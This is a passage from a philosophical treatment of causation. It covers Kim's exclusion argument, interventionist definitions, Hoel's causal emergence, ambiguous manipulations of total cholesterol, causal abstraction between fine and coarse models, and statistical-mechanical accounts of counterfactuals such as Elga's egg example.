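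McDonnell, like Woodward, prefers to treat proportionality as a virtue of explanations. On this view, the monkey's intention may explain its reaching better than N₁₁ does, but Kim's argument was about causes. Causes could all be physical even if good explanations are not limited to physics, and proportionality does not rule this out.

A follower of Lewis has a simpler answer. The monkey does not reach if we remove the intention completely, or if we remove N₁₁ completely without putting another realiser in its place. Both are therefore causes, and the fourth principle is false. This answer needs neither ties between worlds nor proportionality, and it keeps the dog and Suzy as causes. It does give the reaching two simultaneous causes. Kim objected to the second because he thought the realiser had already done all the producing, but a counterfactual theorist has no reason to accept that.

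### Changing a coarse state and nothing else

On Woodward's theory, we find out whether one variable causes another by intervening on the first. The theory originally required the intervention to affect the second variable only through the first, without disturbing any other cause of the second. When we test whether a drug works, for example, we have to make sure the injection itself doesn't heal the patient.

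In 2009 Michael Baumgartner argued that coarse states can never pass such a test. Let *M* be the monkey's intention, *P* its neural state and *B* its reaching. Because *M* supervenes on *P*, nobody can change *M* without changing *P*. But *P* also causes *B*, so anything that changes *M* also affects *B* through *P* and does not count as an intervention on *M* with respect to *B*. Holding *P* fixed does not help, because *M* would then be fixed too. No intervention on *M* with respect to *B* is possible, so *M* does not cause *B*. The same reasoning applies to the water in Nora's kettle, because nobody can lower its temperature and leave every molecule moving as before.

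The conclusion is close to Kim's, but Baumgartner reaches it without the fourth principle. It is also awkward for Woodward, who wanted a theory that fits how scientists work, because scientists routinely change temperatures.

Woodward replied by amending the definition. As McDonnell reports, he restricted the original to models in which each variable can take any of its values regardless of the others' values. Models that contain both *M* and *P* don't meet this condition. For them, the new definition allows an intervention on *M* to change *P* as well, and no longer requires us to hold *P* fixed. We can change the monkey's intention along with its neural state, see that it reaches for something else, and conclude that the intention was a cause. Woodward presented the amendment as a clarification of what he had always meant.

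Critics, including Baumgartner, charge that the amendment assumes what it was supposed to show. Suppose that the intention, *M*, has no effect on *B*, and *P* alone causes *B*. Changing *M* in the newly permitted way still changes *P*, which in turn changes *B*. The experiment has the same result whether or not *M* is a cause, so the result is evidence that *M* is a cause only if we have already decided that *P*'s influence doesn't count against *M*.

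The charge seems right, but it applies equally to the claim that *M* is idle. We can show that the lamp on Nora's kettle is idle by unscrewing the bulb, but we can't remove an intention and leave its realiser in place. No experiment could show either that *M* does nothing or that it does something beyond what *P* does. Woodward's amendment is better understood as a decision about what to call a cause, and the case for it is that the old definition would have counted nearly every cause outside fundamental physics as idle.

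### More information at the coarse level

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel claims that a coarse level can do *more* causal work than the fine level beneath it. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures causal work with a quantity called effective information. Imagine an experimenter who sets a system to a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely, and then looks at which state comes next. Let *C* be the chosen state and *E* the next one. Then:

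*EI = H(E) − H(E | C)*

*H(E)* is the uncertainty about the next state, in bits, for someone who doesn't know which state the experimenter chose, and *H(E | C)* is the average uncertainty that remains once they know. A two-position light switch that works perfectly has 1 bit of effective information. A dial with 256 positions, each giving its own brightness, has 8 bits.

One of Hoel's examples is a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves at random to 1, 2 or 3, each with a probability of 1/3. From state 4 it always stays in state 4. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so *H(E)* is 2 bits. Three-quarters of the time the choice is 1, 2 or 3, which leaves three equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The rest of the time there is none. Therefore:

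*EI (fine) = 2 − (3/4 × 1.585) ≈ 0.81 bits*

Now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single coarse state, A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter chooses A half the time and B half the time, *H(E)* is 1 bit and no uncertainty remains once we know the choice:

*EI (coarse) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit*

Hoel calls this gain causal emergence. He compares it to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages over a noisy line but delivers them reliably. The coarse level leaves out the random movement among states 1, 2 and 3, so it has no noise.

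But the two calculations also differ in how often the experimenter tries each state. State 4 comes up a quarter of the time in the fine test and half the time in the coarse one. If the experimenter matches the coarse test by choosing fine states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and 4 half the time, *H(E)* is about 1.79 bits and *H(E | C)* is half of 1.585, or about 0.79. The difference is exactly 1 bit, so the gain disappears.

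| How often the experimenter chooses states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information at the fine level | Information at the coarse level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top figure in the fine column with the bottom figure in the coarse column. Within each row, the two figures are the same. In general, if the sampling is the same at both levels, merging states can lose information but never add any.

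### The dispute over sampling

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this objection in a blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, and stood by the post after Hoel responded. Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, later replied that using the same sampling at both levels is not a fair comparison. If the coarse test had to match the fine one, we would have to weight the positions of a light switch by how many atomic arrangements each has, but we can find out whether a switch works without counting atoms. If the fine test had to match the coarse one, the experimenter would be treating the fine states as members of coarse groups, so the test would no longer be purely fine-grained.

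Hoel is right about how people test light switches, but this doesn't show that the coarse state does anything its realisers don't. An experimenter who knows only about the fine states can try state 4 half the time, and will then find the full bit of information. Hoel's comparison with communication supports this. The capacity of a line is the most information it can carry under any choice of inputs, and Hoel accepts that no coarse model can exceed it. So the best fine-grained experiment always does at least as well as the best coarse one. Hoel also concedes that nobody has proved that effective information is the one correct measure of causation, and calls that a stronger criticism than Aaronson's.

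Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that equal sampling is an artificial addition, since nothing in a natural system need try its states equally often. Hoel's method can also merge states with quite different effects, which makes it ambiguous what setting the coarse state would do. And whether a coarse level emerges can depend on how often we look. In one of their examples, a system has three states with these probabilities of moving to each state:

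| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Merging states 1 and 2 raises the effective information from about 0.28 to 0.31 bits over one step but lowers it from 0.052 to 0.049 bits over two, so there is emergence over one step but not over two. If emergence were a fact about the system, it should not disappear when someone measures the system half as often.

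### Hoel's later version

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, changes the measure, partly to answer the complaint about sampling. He now starts from two features of a causal relation. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect is probable given the cause, and necessary to the extent that the effect is improbable without it. Averaged over a whole system and expressed in terms of uncertainty, these lead to a score between 0 and 1. For a system with *n* states, the score equals the old measure divided by log₂ *n*:

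*CP = EI / log₂ n*

In the four-state example, the fine level scores 0.81/2, or about 0.41, and the coarse level scores 1/1, or 1. Hoel still recommends equal sampling at each level, but says that gains no longer depend on it. This is true of the example, because if we sample the fine states as the coarse test does, the fine level scores 1/2 and the coarse level still scores 1.

However, both levels carry the same 1 bit under that sampling, so the whole gain comes from dividing by 2 at the fine level and by 1 at the coarse level. Hoel also describes a system of eight states in two groups of four, where each state moves at random within its own group. Both levels then carry 1 bit even with equal sampling, so there is no emergence by the old measure. By the new one, the fine level scores 1/3 and the coarse level scores 1. Hoel regards this as a case the old measure missed, but the coarse level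 may score higher simply because it is easier to predict the system's group than its exact state.

Kim asked about two candidate causes of one effect, so a fairer test keeps the effect the same. In the four-state system, the effect could be that the system is in group A at the next step. Being in state 1 now guarantees this, and so does being in group A. But being in state 1 is not necessary, because states 2 and 3 would also have led to A. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat that reads 20°C. Many other arrangements of the particles in the room would have given that reading, whereas the temperature was necessary for it. This difference between the levels is real, but List and Menzies had already described it with their second counterfactual, and McDonnell's objections apply here too.

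Hoel has also softened his view of exclusion. He used to hold that the level with the most effective information was the causal one and could exclude the fine level altogether. He now holds that every level can contribute. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) credit each level with the amount by which its score exceeds the best score of any finer level whose states can be merged to produce it. Most levels add nothing. They study a system with five states: one that the system only leaves, two that it cycles between, and two in which it stays for good. These states can be grouped in 52 ways, but only five groupings contribute, and the one that contributes most sorts the states into those three kinds.

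*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work by other researchers, who add the requirement that a coarse state predict the fine states to a set accuracy. The four-state example would do badly on this requirement, since knowing that the system is in group A leaves three equally likely states.

On all versions of the theory, a coarse level can add something only if fine states have random effects or several of them lead to the same next state. Otherwise the fine level already scores 1. Lewis assumed deterministic laws under which two worlds that are alike at any time are alike at all times. Under such laws, each complete state of the universe would lead to exactly one next state, and no two would lead to the same one. Hoel answers that scientific models almost never cover the whole universe, and that a model of anything smaller will contain noise from outside.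 But under Lewis's laws this noise would reflect only what the model leaves out, and a more complete fine-grained model would remove it.

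## Coarse variables that can be set in several ways

An experimenter can put Hoel's four-state system into group A by choosing state 1, 2 or 3. The choice doesn't matter, because all three lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Many other coarse variables can be set to the same value in ways that lead to different outcomes, so it is unclear what would happen if the variable had that value.

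In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, and that LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it. Each kind can be low or high, and total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are high. In this invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, and neither makes the other more likely.

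| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

If someone's total cholesterol were medium, their risk of heart disease would be 0.1 with high HDL and 0.8 with high LDL. The rate in the whole population is 0.484, so one way of setting the total to medium makes heart disease much rarer and the other makes it much more common. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation, because the value of the total does not determine the values of the variables that affect the disease.

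Observing people whose total is already medium does not settle the question. Their rate of heart disease is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 0.61, because nearly three-quarters of them have high LDL. An intervention would produce the same rate only if it produced the same proportion of people with high LDL.

### Why a randomised trial would hide the problem

Suppose researchers put a random half of their participants on a diet that brings their total cholesterol to a medium level, while the other half eat as before. If the diet works by raising HDL and keeping LDL low, about 10% of the dieters get heart disease, compared with 48% of the others, and a medium total seems to protect people. If the diet does the reverse, 80% of the dieters get heart disease, and a medium total seems dangerous. If it has the first effect on 45% of the dieters and the second on the rest, about 48.5% of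 them get heart disease, and the total seems not to matter.

The researchers couldn't detect this problem from any one of these trials. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't reveal which realiser the diet produces, and repeating the trial with the same diet would give the same result. Only a trial with a different diet would give a different result. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) say in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that this happened with real diets, with some experiments finding that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease and others finding the opposite.

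Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. Standard methods for estimating a treatment's effect assume that every version of it would affect a given person in the same way. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that research on whether obesity shortens life often breaks this assumption. People can lower their body mass index by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking, and nobody would expect these to lengthen their lives equally. Hernán and Taubman recommended asking about specific interventions instead, such as a particular programme of exercise.

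Tyler VanderWeele and Hernán showed in 2013 that an ordinary estimate can still be meaningful when the versions differ. If nothing else distorts the comparison, it estimates the average result of giving people versions at random, in the proportions already in use. The figure of 0.61 is a correct estimate of this kind, but few patients would ask about that average.

Judea Pearl objected in 2018 that obesity can have a well-defined effect even if nobody can set it directly. This may be true of a variable that enters the equations separately. But total cholesterol is just HDL and LDL together, and in this example the risk of heart disease depends on each of them separately, so the total has no single effect that a better experiment could find.

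### When the total is enough

In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the risks of heart disease. The risk is now 0.1 with a low total, 0.3 with a medium one and 0.8 with a high one, whichever kind of cholesterol produces that total. The question of what the risk would be if the total were medium now has one answer, 0.3, which is also the risk observed among people with a medium total.

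The total can be a good variable for predicting heart disease and still be ambiguous for other effects. In both examples, HDL also causes a second disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL. Setting the total to medium therefore gives a 90% or 20% risk of that disease, depending on whether HDL is high or low.

The second disease also lets us detect the problem without measuring HDL or LDL. In the first example, among people with a medium total, about 36% of those with the second disease have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it, because the second disease is a sign of high HDL. In the second example, both figures are 30%. So if the second disease still helps to predict heart disease once we know the total, the same total may cover mixes of HDL and LDL that affect heart disease differently.

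The reverse inference is less secure, because two realisers could have different effects that happen to balance out in the data. Methods for inferring causes from data usually assume that such coincidences don't occur. Spirtes and Scheines have to relax this assumption, because applying it strictly would also rule out their second example, in which HDL and LDL happen to have exactly matching effects.

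### What to say when the realisers disagree

The safest answer to the question about a medium total is to report both risks, 0.1 and 0.8, so that a doctor knows to find out more before recommending anything. But when a variable has very many realisers, the range can be too wide to be useful. A room's average temperature could be 20°C with one corner hot enough to start a fire and the rest freezing, so the possible outcomes at that average include a house fire.

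We could instead average over the realisers, but the result depends on how we weight them. Equal weights give a risk of 0.45, below the population's rate of 0.484, so a medium total would seem good for people. Weighting the realisers by how common they are is also a natural choice, but it gives a risk of 0.61, so a medium total would seem bad.

Averaging makes more sense when we know how someone will set the variable. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, point out that a heater with a fan will probably spread the heat fairly evenly, so we can give the strange arrangements very little weight. These weights reflect how that heater spreads heat, so another heater might need different ones.

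On Lewis's theory, the realiser is whichever one occurs in the closest world. Suppose Omar has low HDL and low LDL, and last year he nearly started taking a drug that raises HDL. The closest world where his total cholesterol is medium may be one where he took the drug, so his risk would have been 0.1. His neighbour has the same HDL and LDL levels but nearly took a job in a bakery, where he would have eaten enough pastries to raise his LDL, so his risk would have been 0.8. These answers may be right about what nearly happened to the two men, but they are useless as advice about cholesterol. If worlds where Omar's HDL is higher and worlds where his LDL is higher are equally close, it is true that his risk would have been either 0.1 or 0.8, but it is not true that it would have been 0.1, nor that it would have been 0.8.

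The remaining option is to drop the total and use only HDL and LDL. This is the right response to the first example, but it would discard a good variable in the second. It also may not end the difficulty, because LDL could itself turn out to have several kinds with different effects. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) proposes a less drastic solution, which is to keep the total in the same model as its components and add the rule that they must sum to it. To raise the total, a modeller must then specify which components are free to change, which makes the ambiguity explicit.

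### The definition of causal abstraction

None of these answers lets us determine in advance when a coarse variable is safe to use. Causal abstraction is meant to do this. It is a relation between a fine and a coarse structural causal model of the same system. The relation holds when intervening at either level gives matching results.

The version that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed, which they call an exact transformation, uses two maps. The first, τ, takes each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse model, for example from "high HDL, low LDL" to "medium total". The second, ω, takes each allowed intervention on the fine model to an intervention on the coarse model. Let F(*i*) be the probabilities of the fine states after a fine intervention *i*, and let C(*j*) be the probabilities of the coarse states after a coarse intervention *j*. Then for every allowed *i*:

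*τ(F(i)) = C(ω(i))*

On the left, we intervene in the fine model and then translate the result, while on the right, we translate the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. The condition requires both routes to give the same probabilities. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the requirement also applies to the undisturbed system.

ω must meet two requirements. First, every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that the coarse model includes only changes that someone could make. Second, if one fine intervention only adds a step to another, the coarse counterpart of the longer intervention must not undo what the coarse counterpart of the shorter one did.

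The first cholesterol example fails this test. Raising only HDL and raising only LDL both translate into "set the total to medium", but the coarse model can give only one risk of heart disease for that setting, which can't match both 0.1 and 0.8. The second example passes if the coarse model contains just the total and heart disease. Both ways of setting the total to medium give a risk of 0.3, and with no intervention both models give an overall rate of 0.244. The example fails if we add the second disease to the coarse model.

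Restricting the allowed interventions can solve the problem in the first example. Suppose that every available diet that produces a medium total does so by raising LDL. A coarse model can then correctly give a disease risk of 0.8 when someone sets the total to medium. To also give the correct risk of 0.61 for people observed to have a medium total, it must include a hidden factor that affects both the total and the disease, even though the fine model has no such factor. So whether total cholesterol is an acceptable variable depends partly on what people can do to change it. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples would also fail with a larger set of interventions.

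### A stricter version

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is too permissive because it lets a modeller choose ω separately from τ. One of their examples can be adapted to a switch and a lamp. In the first model the switch controls the lamp, and in the second they are unconnected. The only interventions allowed on the first model set the switch, while the only ones allowed on the second set the switch and the lamp both on or both off. The switch and the lamp match after every allowed intervention in both models, so each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though only the first contains a causal connection.

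Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ, the map from fine states to coarse states, determine which interventions correspond. A fine intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if τ maps the fine states it allows to exactly the coarse states that the coarse intervention allows. Raising HDL without fixing LDL has no coarse counterpart, because it allows a medium or high total but not a low one. They also require every coarse state to be realised by at least one fine state.

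Their definition must also hold in each individual set of circumstances, not just on average. Suppose 30% of people would get heart disease with high HDL alone and 30% would get it with high LDL alone, but these are different people. The second cholesterol example still meets Rubenstein and colleagues' condition, because the rates are equal. But if Ida would get the disease with high LDL alone and not with high HDL alone, there is no answer to whether she would get it with a medium total. Spirtes and Scheines's figures don't show whether there are people like Ida. The stricter condition is the relevant one when asking what caused a particular person's illness.

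In the most useful case, which Beckers and Halpern call constructive abstraction, each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine variables, as total cholesterol summarises HDL and LDL. Some natural coarse variables overlap, such as the number of black pixels in the top half of a 100 × 100 pixel picture and the number in the left half. We can't set these counts independently, because if the top half is entirely black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. Strong abstraction is slightly weaker than constructive abstraction, but it still requires every coarse intervention to be possible. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from technical exceptions, strong abstractions are always constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are not.

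### Votes, factories and distant planets

Causal abstraction gives clear results for aggregates. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can show two advertisements and members of a group are equally likely to respond to each. The coarse model contains the advertisements, the number of votes from each group and the winner. It works for questions about a group's votes because the winner depends only on the totals. But no coarse intervention corresponds to changing one member's vote, since the other 32 votes in the group could still produce almost any total, so the model cannot be used for questions about individual voters.

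Contributions can also form a good aggregate without being interchangeable. Suppose that each tonne of soot from one factory adds 3 units of pollution to the air of Ashby and 1 to that of Barton, while each tonne from another factory adds 2 units to each town. Every tonne adds 4 units altogether. The average pollution in the two towns therefore depends only on the factories' average emissions, and it makes no difference which factory emits more. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If each of *n* causes adds the same total amount, *a*, across *m* effects, then:

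*average effect = (an/m) × average cause + background*

Here *n* and *m* are both 2 and *a* is 4, so average pollution is four times average emissions plus any background pollution. Someone who lives in Ashby still needs to know which factory the soot came from.

We can apply the same test to the causes that were difficult for Lewis's theory. Each of the following variables has the values "yes" and "no", and the test is whether different ways of setting it to "no" have the same effect.

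| Variable | Two ways of setting it to "no" | Do they have the same effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The target is red | Make it blue, or make it green | Yes, Sophie does not peck |
| The target is scarlet | Make it crimson, or make it blue | No, she pecks at crimson |
| At least 400 bombs fall | Stop 601 bombs, or stop all 1,000 | Yes, the town survives |
| All 1,000 bombs fall | Stop one bomb, or stop all 1,000 | No, 999 bombs destroy the town |
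| Guernica's bombing and the planet's implosion both occur | Stop the bombing, or stop the implosion | No, stopping the implosion does not save the town |

The last row is the most important. Unlike Lewis's test, causal abstraction rejects the sum of the bombing and the implosion no matter how easy or hard each part is to remove.

This approach succeeds here, but it has two drawbacks. The condition also rejects a variable for whether Socrates drank hemlock, unless the modeller rules out interventions in which he drinks arsenic instead. Because both models already contain causal equations, Lewis could not use causal abstraction to define causation.

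Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that when the condition holds, we can treat the coarse variables as causes and not merely as functions of the true causes. Someone who accepts Kim's exclusion argument could reply that the condition guarantees only that the predictions are correct. But it does make coarse interventions legitimate. Setting total cholesterol is setting HDL and LDL in one of several ways, and when the condition holds, we can ignore which way is used.

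### Approximate abstraction

Few scientific variables would pass an exact test. The usual gas laws, for example, fit real gases only approximately. Beckers and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the two routes are. They choose a distance *d* between coarse states, and take the largest distance over all allowed interventions *i* and all background circumstances *u*:

*error = max d(τ(F(u, i)), C(u′, ω(i)))*

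Here F(*u*, *i*) and C(*u′*, ω(*i*)) are the states that the two models predict, and *u′* is the coarse description of *u*, chosen to minimise the error. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact. Which distance to use depends on what the modeller cares about, since one researcher may want accurate predictions of a quantity that another ignores.

If we measure the distance in the first cholesterol example by the difference in risk, the best single figure for a medium total is 0.45. This is a very poor approximation, because it is wrong by 0.35 whichever kind of cholesterol is high.

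Beckers and colleagues also define an average error, which weights the error for each fine intervention by how likely someone is to use that intervention. Suppose 95% of diets that produce a medium total do so by raising LDL, and a coarse model predicts a risk of 0.8. If the prediction is exactly right for those diets and off by 0.7 for the other 5%, the average error is 0.035. Whether the average error or the larger error matters depends on how bad it would be to be wrong about an unusual diet.

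### Testing the measures on simulated systems

Researchers cannot check every intervention in practice, so they have to estimate the error from a sample. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) investigated which measures can distinguish good coarse explanations from bad ones. They built ten simulated systems for which experts agree on the right coarse explanation. These included a gas of particles, a population of predators and prey, a network of genes and an old microprocessor. They then introduced known errors into the explanations, such as the wrong rate of heat diffusion, and compared more than thirty measures.

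Measures of whether the coarse model predicts the system's normal behaviour were unreliable, as were measures of how much information the two models share. One of the study's six specially designed tests shows why. The fine model computes *m* = 2*x* and then *z* = *m* + 3, while the bad explanation computes *m* = 3*x* and then *z* = (2/3)*m* + 3. Both give *z* = 2*x* + 3, so changing *x* never exposes the mistake. Setting *m* to 6 does expose it, because the fine model then gives *z* = 9 and the bad explanation gives *z* = 7.

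Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the Causal Abstraction Error, which is the average distance between the two routes over a sample of interventions. It also tests whether variables left out of the coarse model are irrelevant, by disturbing them and checking whether the result changes. In another of the six tests, a hidden back-up pathway could produce the effect, but it became active only when the omitted variables were disturbed. Versions of the measure without this check did not detect the fault.

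Only the full measure detected all six faults. About 30 interventions were usually enough, though the gas needed more. Rarer faults take more interventions to find, about ten times as many for an explanation that is wrong in one case in a hundred as for one that is wrong in one case in ten.

These results are good evidence that measures based on interventions are better than the alternatives, but weaker evidence that those measures would detect an ambiguous variable. In the gas simulation, the program itself calculated the temperature and pressure, and the particles settled towards equilibrium during each run. The test therefore provides little evidence about a gas with all its heat in one corner. In most of the systems, the explanation omitted no variables that the extra check could disturb. Because the measure is an average, a coarse model can also score well even if it is badly wrong about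 a rare realiser, like the unusual diets above.

### Which map to choose

Méloux and colleagues took each map from fine to coarse states as given, and they warn that a sufficiently contrived map could make a bad explanation pass. This especially concerns people who apply causal abstraction to neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise offer no way to choose among the exact transformations of a model, and there are always several. Every fine model is an exact transformation of itself. A coarse model whose only variable has a single value is also an exact transformation of any fine model, because it makes no predictions that could be wrong.

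A natural rule is to choose the coarsest map that still preserves the effect we want to explain. This is close to proportionality. In the second cholesterol example, the rule selects the total, because each of the three totals has a different risk and the distinction between HDL and LDL makes no further difference. In the first example, all four combinations have different risks, so we can't merge any of them. But we can apply the rule only after choosing the effect. A doctor who also wants to predict the second disease needs to know about HDL in both examples.

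Researchers also still disagree about how to define abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring several definitions into one mathematical framework, but report that there is no consensus on which definition suits which situation.

Even two sets of variables that carry the same information can give different answers about causes. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, notes that whether an action counts as setting one variable depends on which other variables are in the model, since it must leave those alone. In the first cholesterol example, suppose we describe people by their HDL and LDL. If we hold HDL low, raising LDL increases the risk of heart disease from 0.4 to 0.8. We could also describe the same people by their total cholesterol and LDL, which together determine their HDL. If we hold the total at medium, raising LDL means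 lowering HDL, and the risk increases from 0.1 to 0.8. Both figures are correct, but we can't say how much difference LDL makes without specifying what else stays the same.

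## Whether microphysics makes everyday counterfactuals false

A medium total cholesterol is troublesome because its realisers have different effects. An ordinary event has far more realisers, and a few of them have bizarre effects. For example, the molecules in a pail of warm water could move in a way that makes an ice cube form. Two arguments use possibilities like this against everyday counterfactuals. One is an objection to Lewis's ranking of worlds. If the other is sound, nearly every counterfactual that anyone has uttered is false.

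### The egg that Gretta never cracked

At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg onto a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. On Lewis's theory, the closest world where she doesn't crack it should be one where she puts it back in the fridge just before 8:00. Lewis thought that a world where she doesn't crack it but the future still matches ours would need a large miracle to fake traces such as the cooked egg, Gretta's memory and her neighbour's video.

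In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga constructs a world that matches the actual world with only a small miracle. He assumes Newton's laws, under which reversing every particle's velocity makes a process run backwards.

1. Take the state of the world at 8:05 and reverse every velocity. The egg now uncooks, and waves in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell, which seals around it.
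2. Compare this state with all the others that have the same temperatures, pressures and so on. In nearly all of them, the egg just sits in the pan and cools. The states that lead to uncooking are a minute proportion of the total, scattered in tiny specks and thin strands.
3. Almost any slight change to a state that leads to uncooking therefore produces one that doesn't. Moving a few molecules in one part of the pan can be enough, because they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the waves never form.
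4. Reverse the velocities again. The new state differs from the actual state at 8:05 only in those few molecules, but in its past Gretta never cracked the egg.

The completed world has that past up to 8:05, when a small miracle moves the molecules back and the actual future follows. In this world, a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan long ago and gradually became fresher and warmer, until by 8:05 it looked like a freshly cooked egg. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's video came about in equally strange ways. The miracle doesn't have to produce these false traces, because they already exist just before it happens.

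| World where Gretta doesn't crack the egg | Violations of law | When it matches the actual world |
|---|---|---|
| No miracle | None | Never |
| Quiet world | One small miracle | Until just before 8:00 |
| Rotten-egg world | One small miracle | From just after 8:05 |

Lewis's priorities do not favor the quiet world. If the universe's future is longer than its past, the rotten-egg world even has the larger region of perfect match with the actual world.

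Elga says the same thing happens with many other processes, including boiling water, so the problem may also arise for Nora's kettle. Suppose the small miracle happens in the warming water a minute or two after she presses the switch. There could then be a world where she never pressed it but everything after the miracle is as it actually was, including the alarm. If that world is at least as close to the actual world as the one where the alarm stays silent, it is not true that the alarm would have stayed silent if she hadn't pressed the switch.

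### Ruling out strange pasts

The simplest reply is to stipulate that the closest worlds match the actual past until shortly before the supposed change, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett does. This uses no causal terms, as long as we don't define "earlier" and "later" by what causes what. But the stipulation assumes that the future depends on the past and not the reverse, which is what Lewis wanted to explain.

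Another reply appeals to entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic states are compatible with a system's large-scale state. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system almost never decreases. Dunn, in *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011), adds the laws of the special sciences to Lewis's ranking and counts the second law among them. The rotten-egg world then counts as less similar to the actual world because it violates that law on a huge scale.

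The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer go further and try to explain the second law. Nearly all the microscopic states compatible with an ice cube in warm water lead to a smaller cube later. But the underlying laws work equally well in both directions of time, so nearly all of those states also come from a past in which the cube was smaller. This would make it almost certain that the cube formed spontaneously in warm water. In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer avoids this absurd result by adding two laws. The Past Hypothesis says that the universe began in a particular large-scale state with very low entropy. The other law gives a uniform probability distribution over the microscopic states compatible with that beginning. Albert and Loewer call the underlying laws and these two additions together the Mentaculus.

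Lewis could accept both additions as laws. On his view, the laws belong to the true system that best combines simplicity with information, and these two add a lot of information while making the system only slightly less simple. But Albert leaves the exact initial state for future cosmology to determine. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) objects that the more we leave to future physics, the less we achieve by calling the hypothesis a law.

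The rotten-egg world starts with high entropy, so it violates the Past Hypothesis. But Loewer doubts that adding the two laws to Lewis's ranking is enough. There may be a world that begins in the right state and departs from actual history by a small miracle just before Nixon presses the nuclear button. Then, by an incredible fluke, his pressing it leaves so few traces that another small miracle restores the actual future. Loewer can't prove that there is such a world, and almost no worlds would be like it. But on Lewis's theory, a single one would make it false that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war, because the closest world determines whether the counterfactual is true, however improbable that world is.

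### Probabilities in place of closeness

Loewer therefore replaces closeness with probability, starting with decisions. Let M(*t*) be the large-scale state of the world at time *t*, described by temperatures, densities and similar quantities in small regions. Let P be the probability that the Mentaculus gives. Then:

*"If someone decided D at t, the probability of B would be x" is true if and only if P(B | M(t) ∧ D) = x.*

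Loewer treats a decision as a brain event too small to show up in M(*t*), so we can hold M(*t*) fixed while supposing a different decision. M(*t*) contains many records of the past, such as footprints, but no comparable records of the future. A different decision therefore makes almost no difference to the probability of recorded past events, but it can greatly change the probability of future events. Loewer's account thus gives the right direction of dependence without assuming it.

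Just before eight, the large-scale state of Nora's kitchen includes a full kettle and a working smoke alarm. The probability of the alarm sounding is high if she decides to press the switch and very low if she decides not to. By Lewis's probabilistic test, her decision is a cause of the alarm sounding. There may still be possible worlds where she decides not to press the switch and the alarm sounds anyway, but they hardly affect the probability.

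Loewer says this account doesn't appeal to causation. But he supposes, perhaps as a fiction, that people directly control their decisions, and control sounds like a causal notion. The account also has trouble with suppositions that aren't about decisions. For these, Loewer goes back to the latest time when an event about as probable as a decision could have led to the supposed change.

Suppose the lamp on Nora's kettle had not lit. If the bulb was in good condition, it was very unlikely to fail, so the latest suitable event may be her deciding not to press the switch. Given the state of the kitchen just before that decision, and that the lamp stays dark, the water probably stays cold. The lamp's lighting therefore seems to be a cause of the boiling, which is the mistake Lewis avoided by rejecting backtracking. Loewer admits a similar problem, since his account implies that if there had been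 a nuclear war, someone would have pressed the button. He suggests that facts about what people can control might solve it, but leaves the details for later.

Facts about control help with the lamp. If Nora decided to unscrew the bulb and press the switch anyway, the water would still boil. But to choose this test, we must already know that unscrewing the bulb doesn't affect the water in some other way. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, Heitmann (2024) combines the Mentaculus with structural causal models and says it is "far from obvious" that we can define such a test without referring to the surrounding causal structure.

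### Would and might

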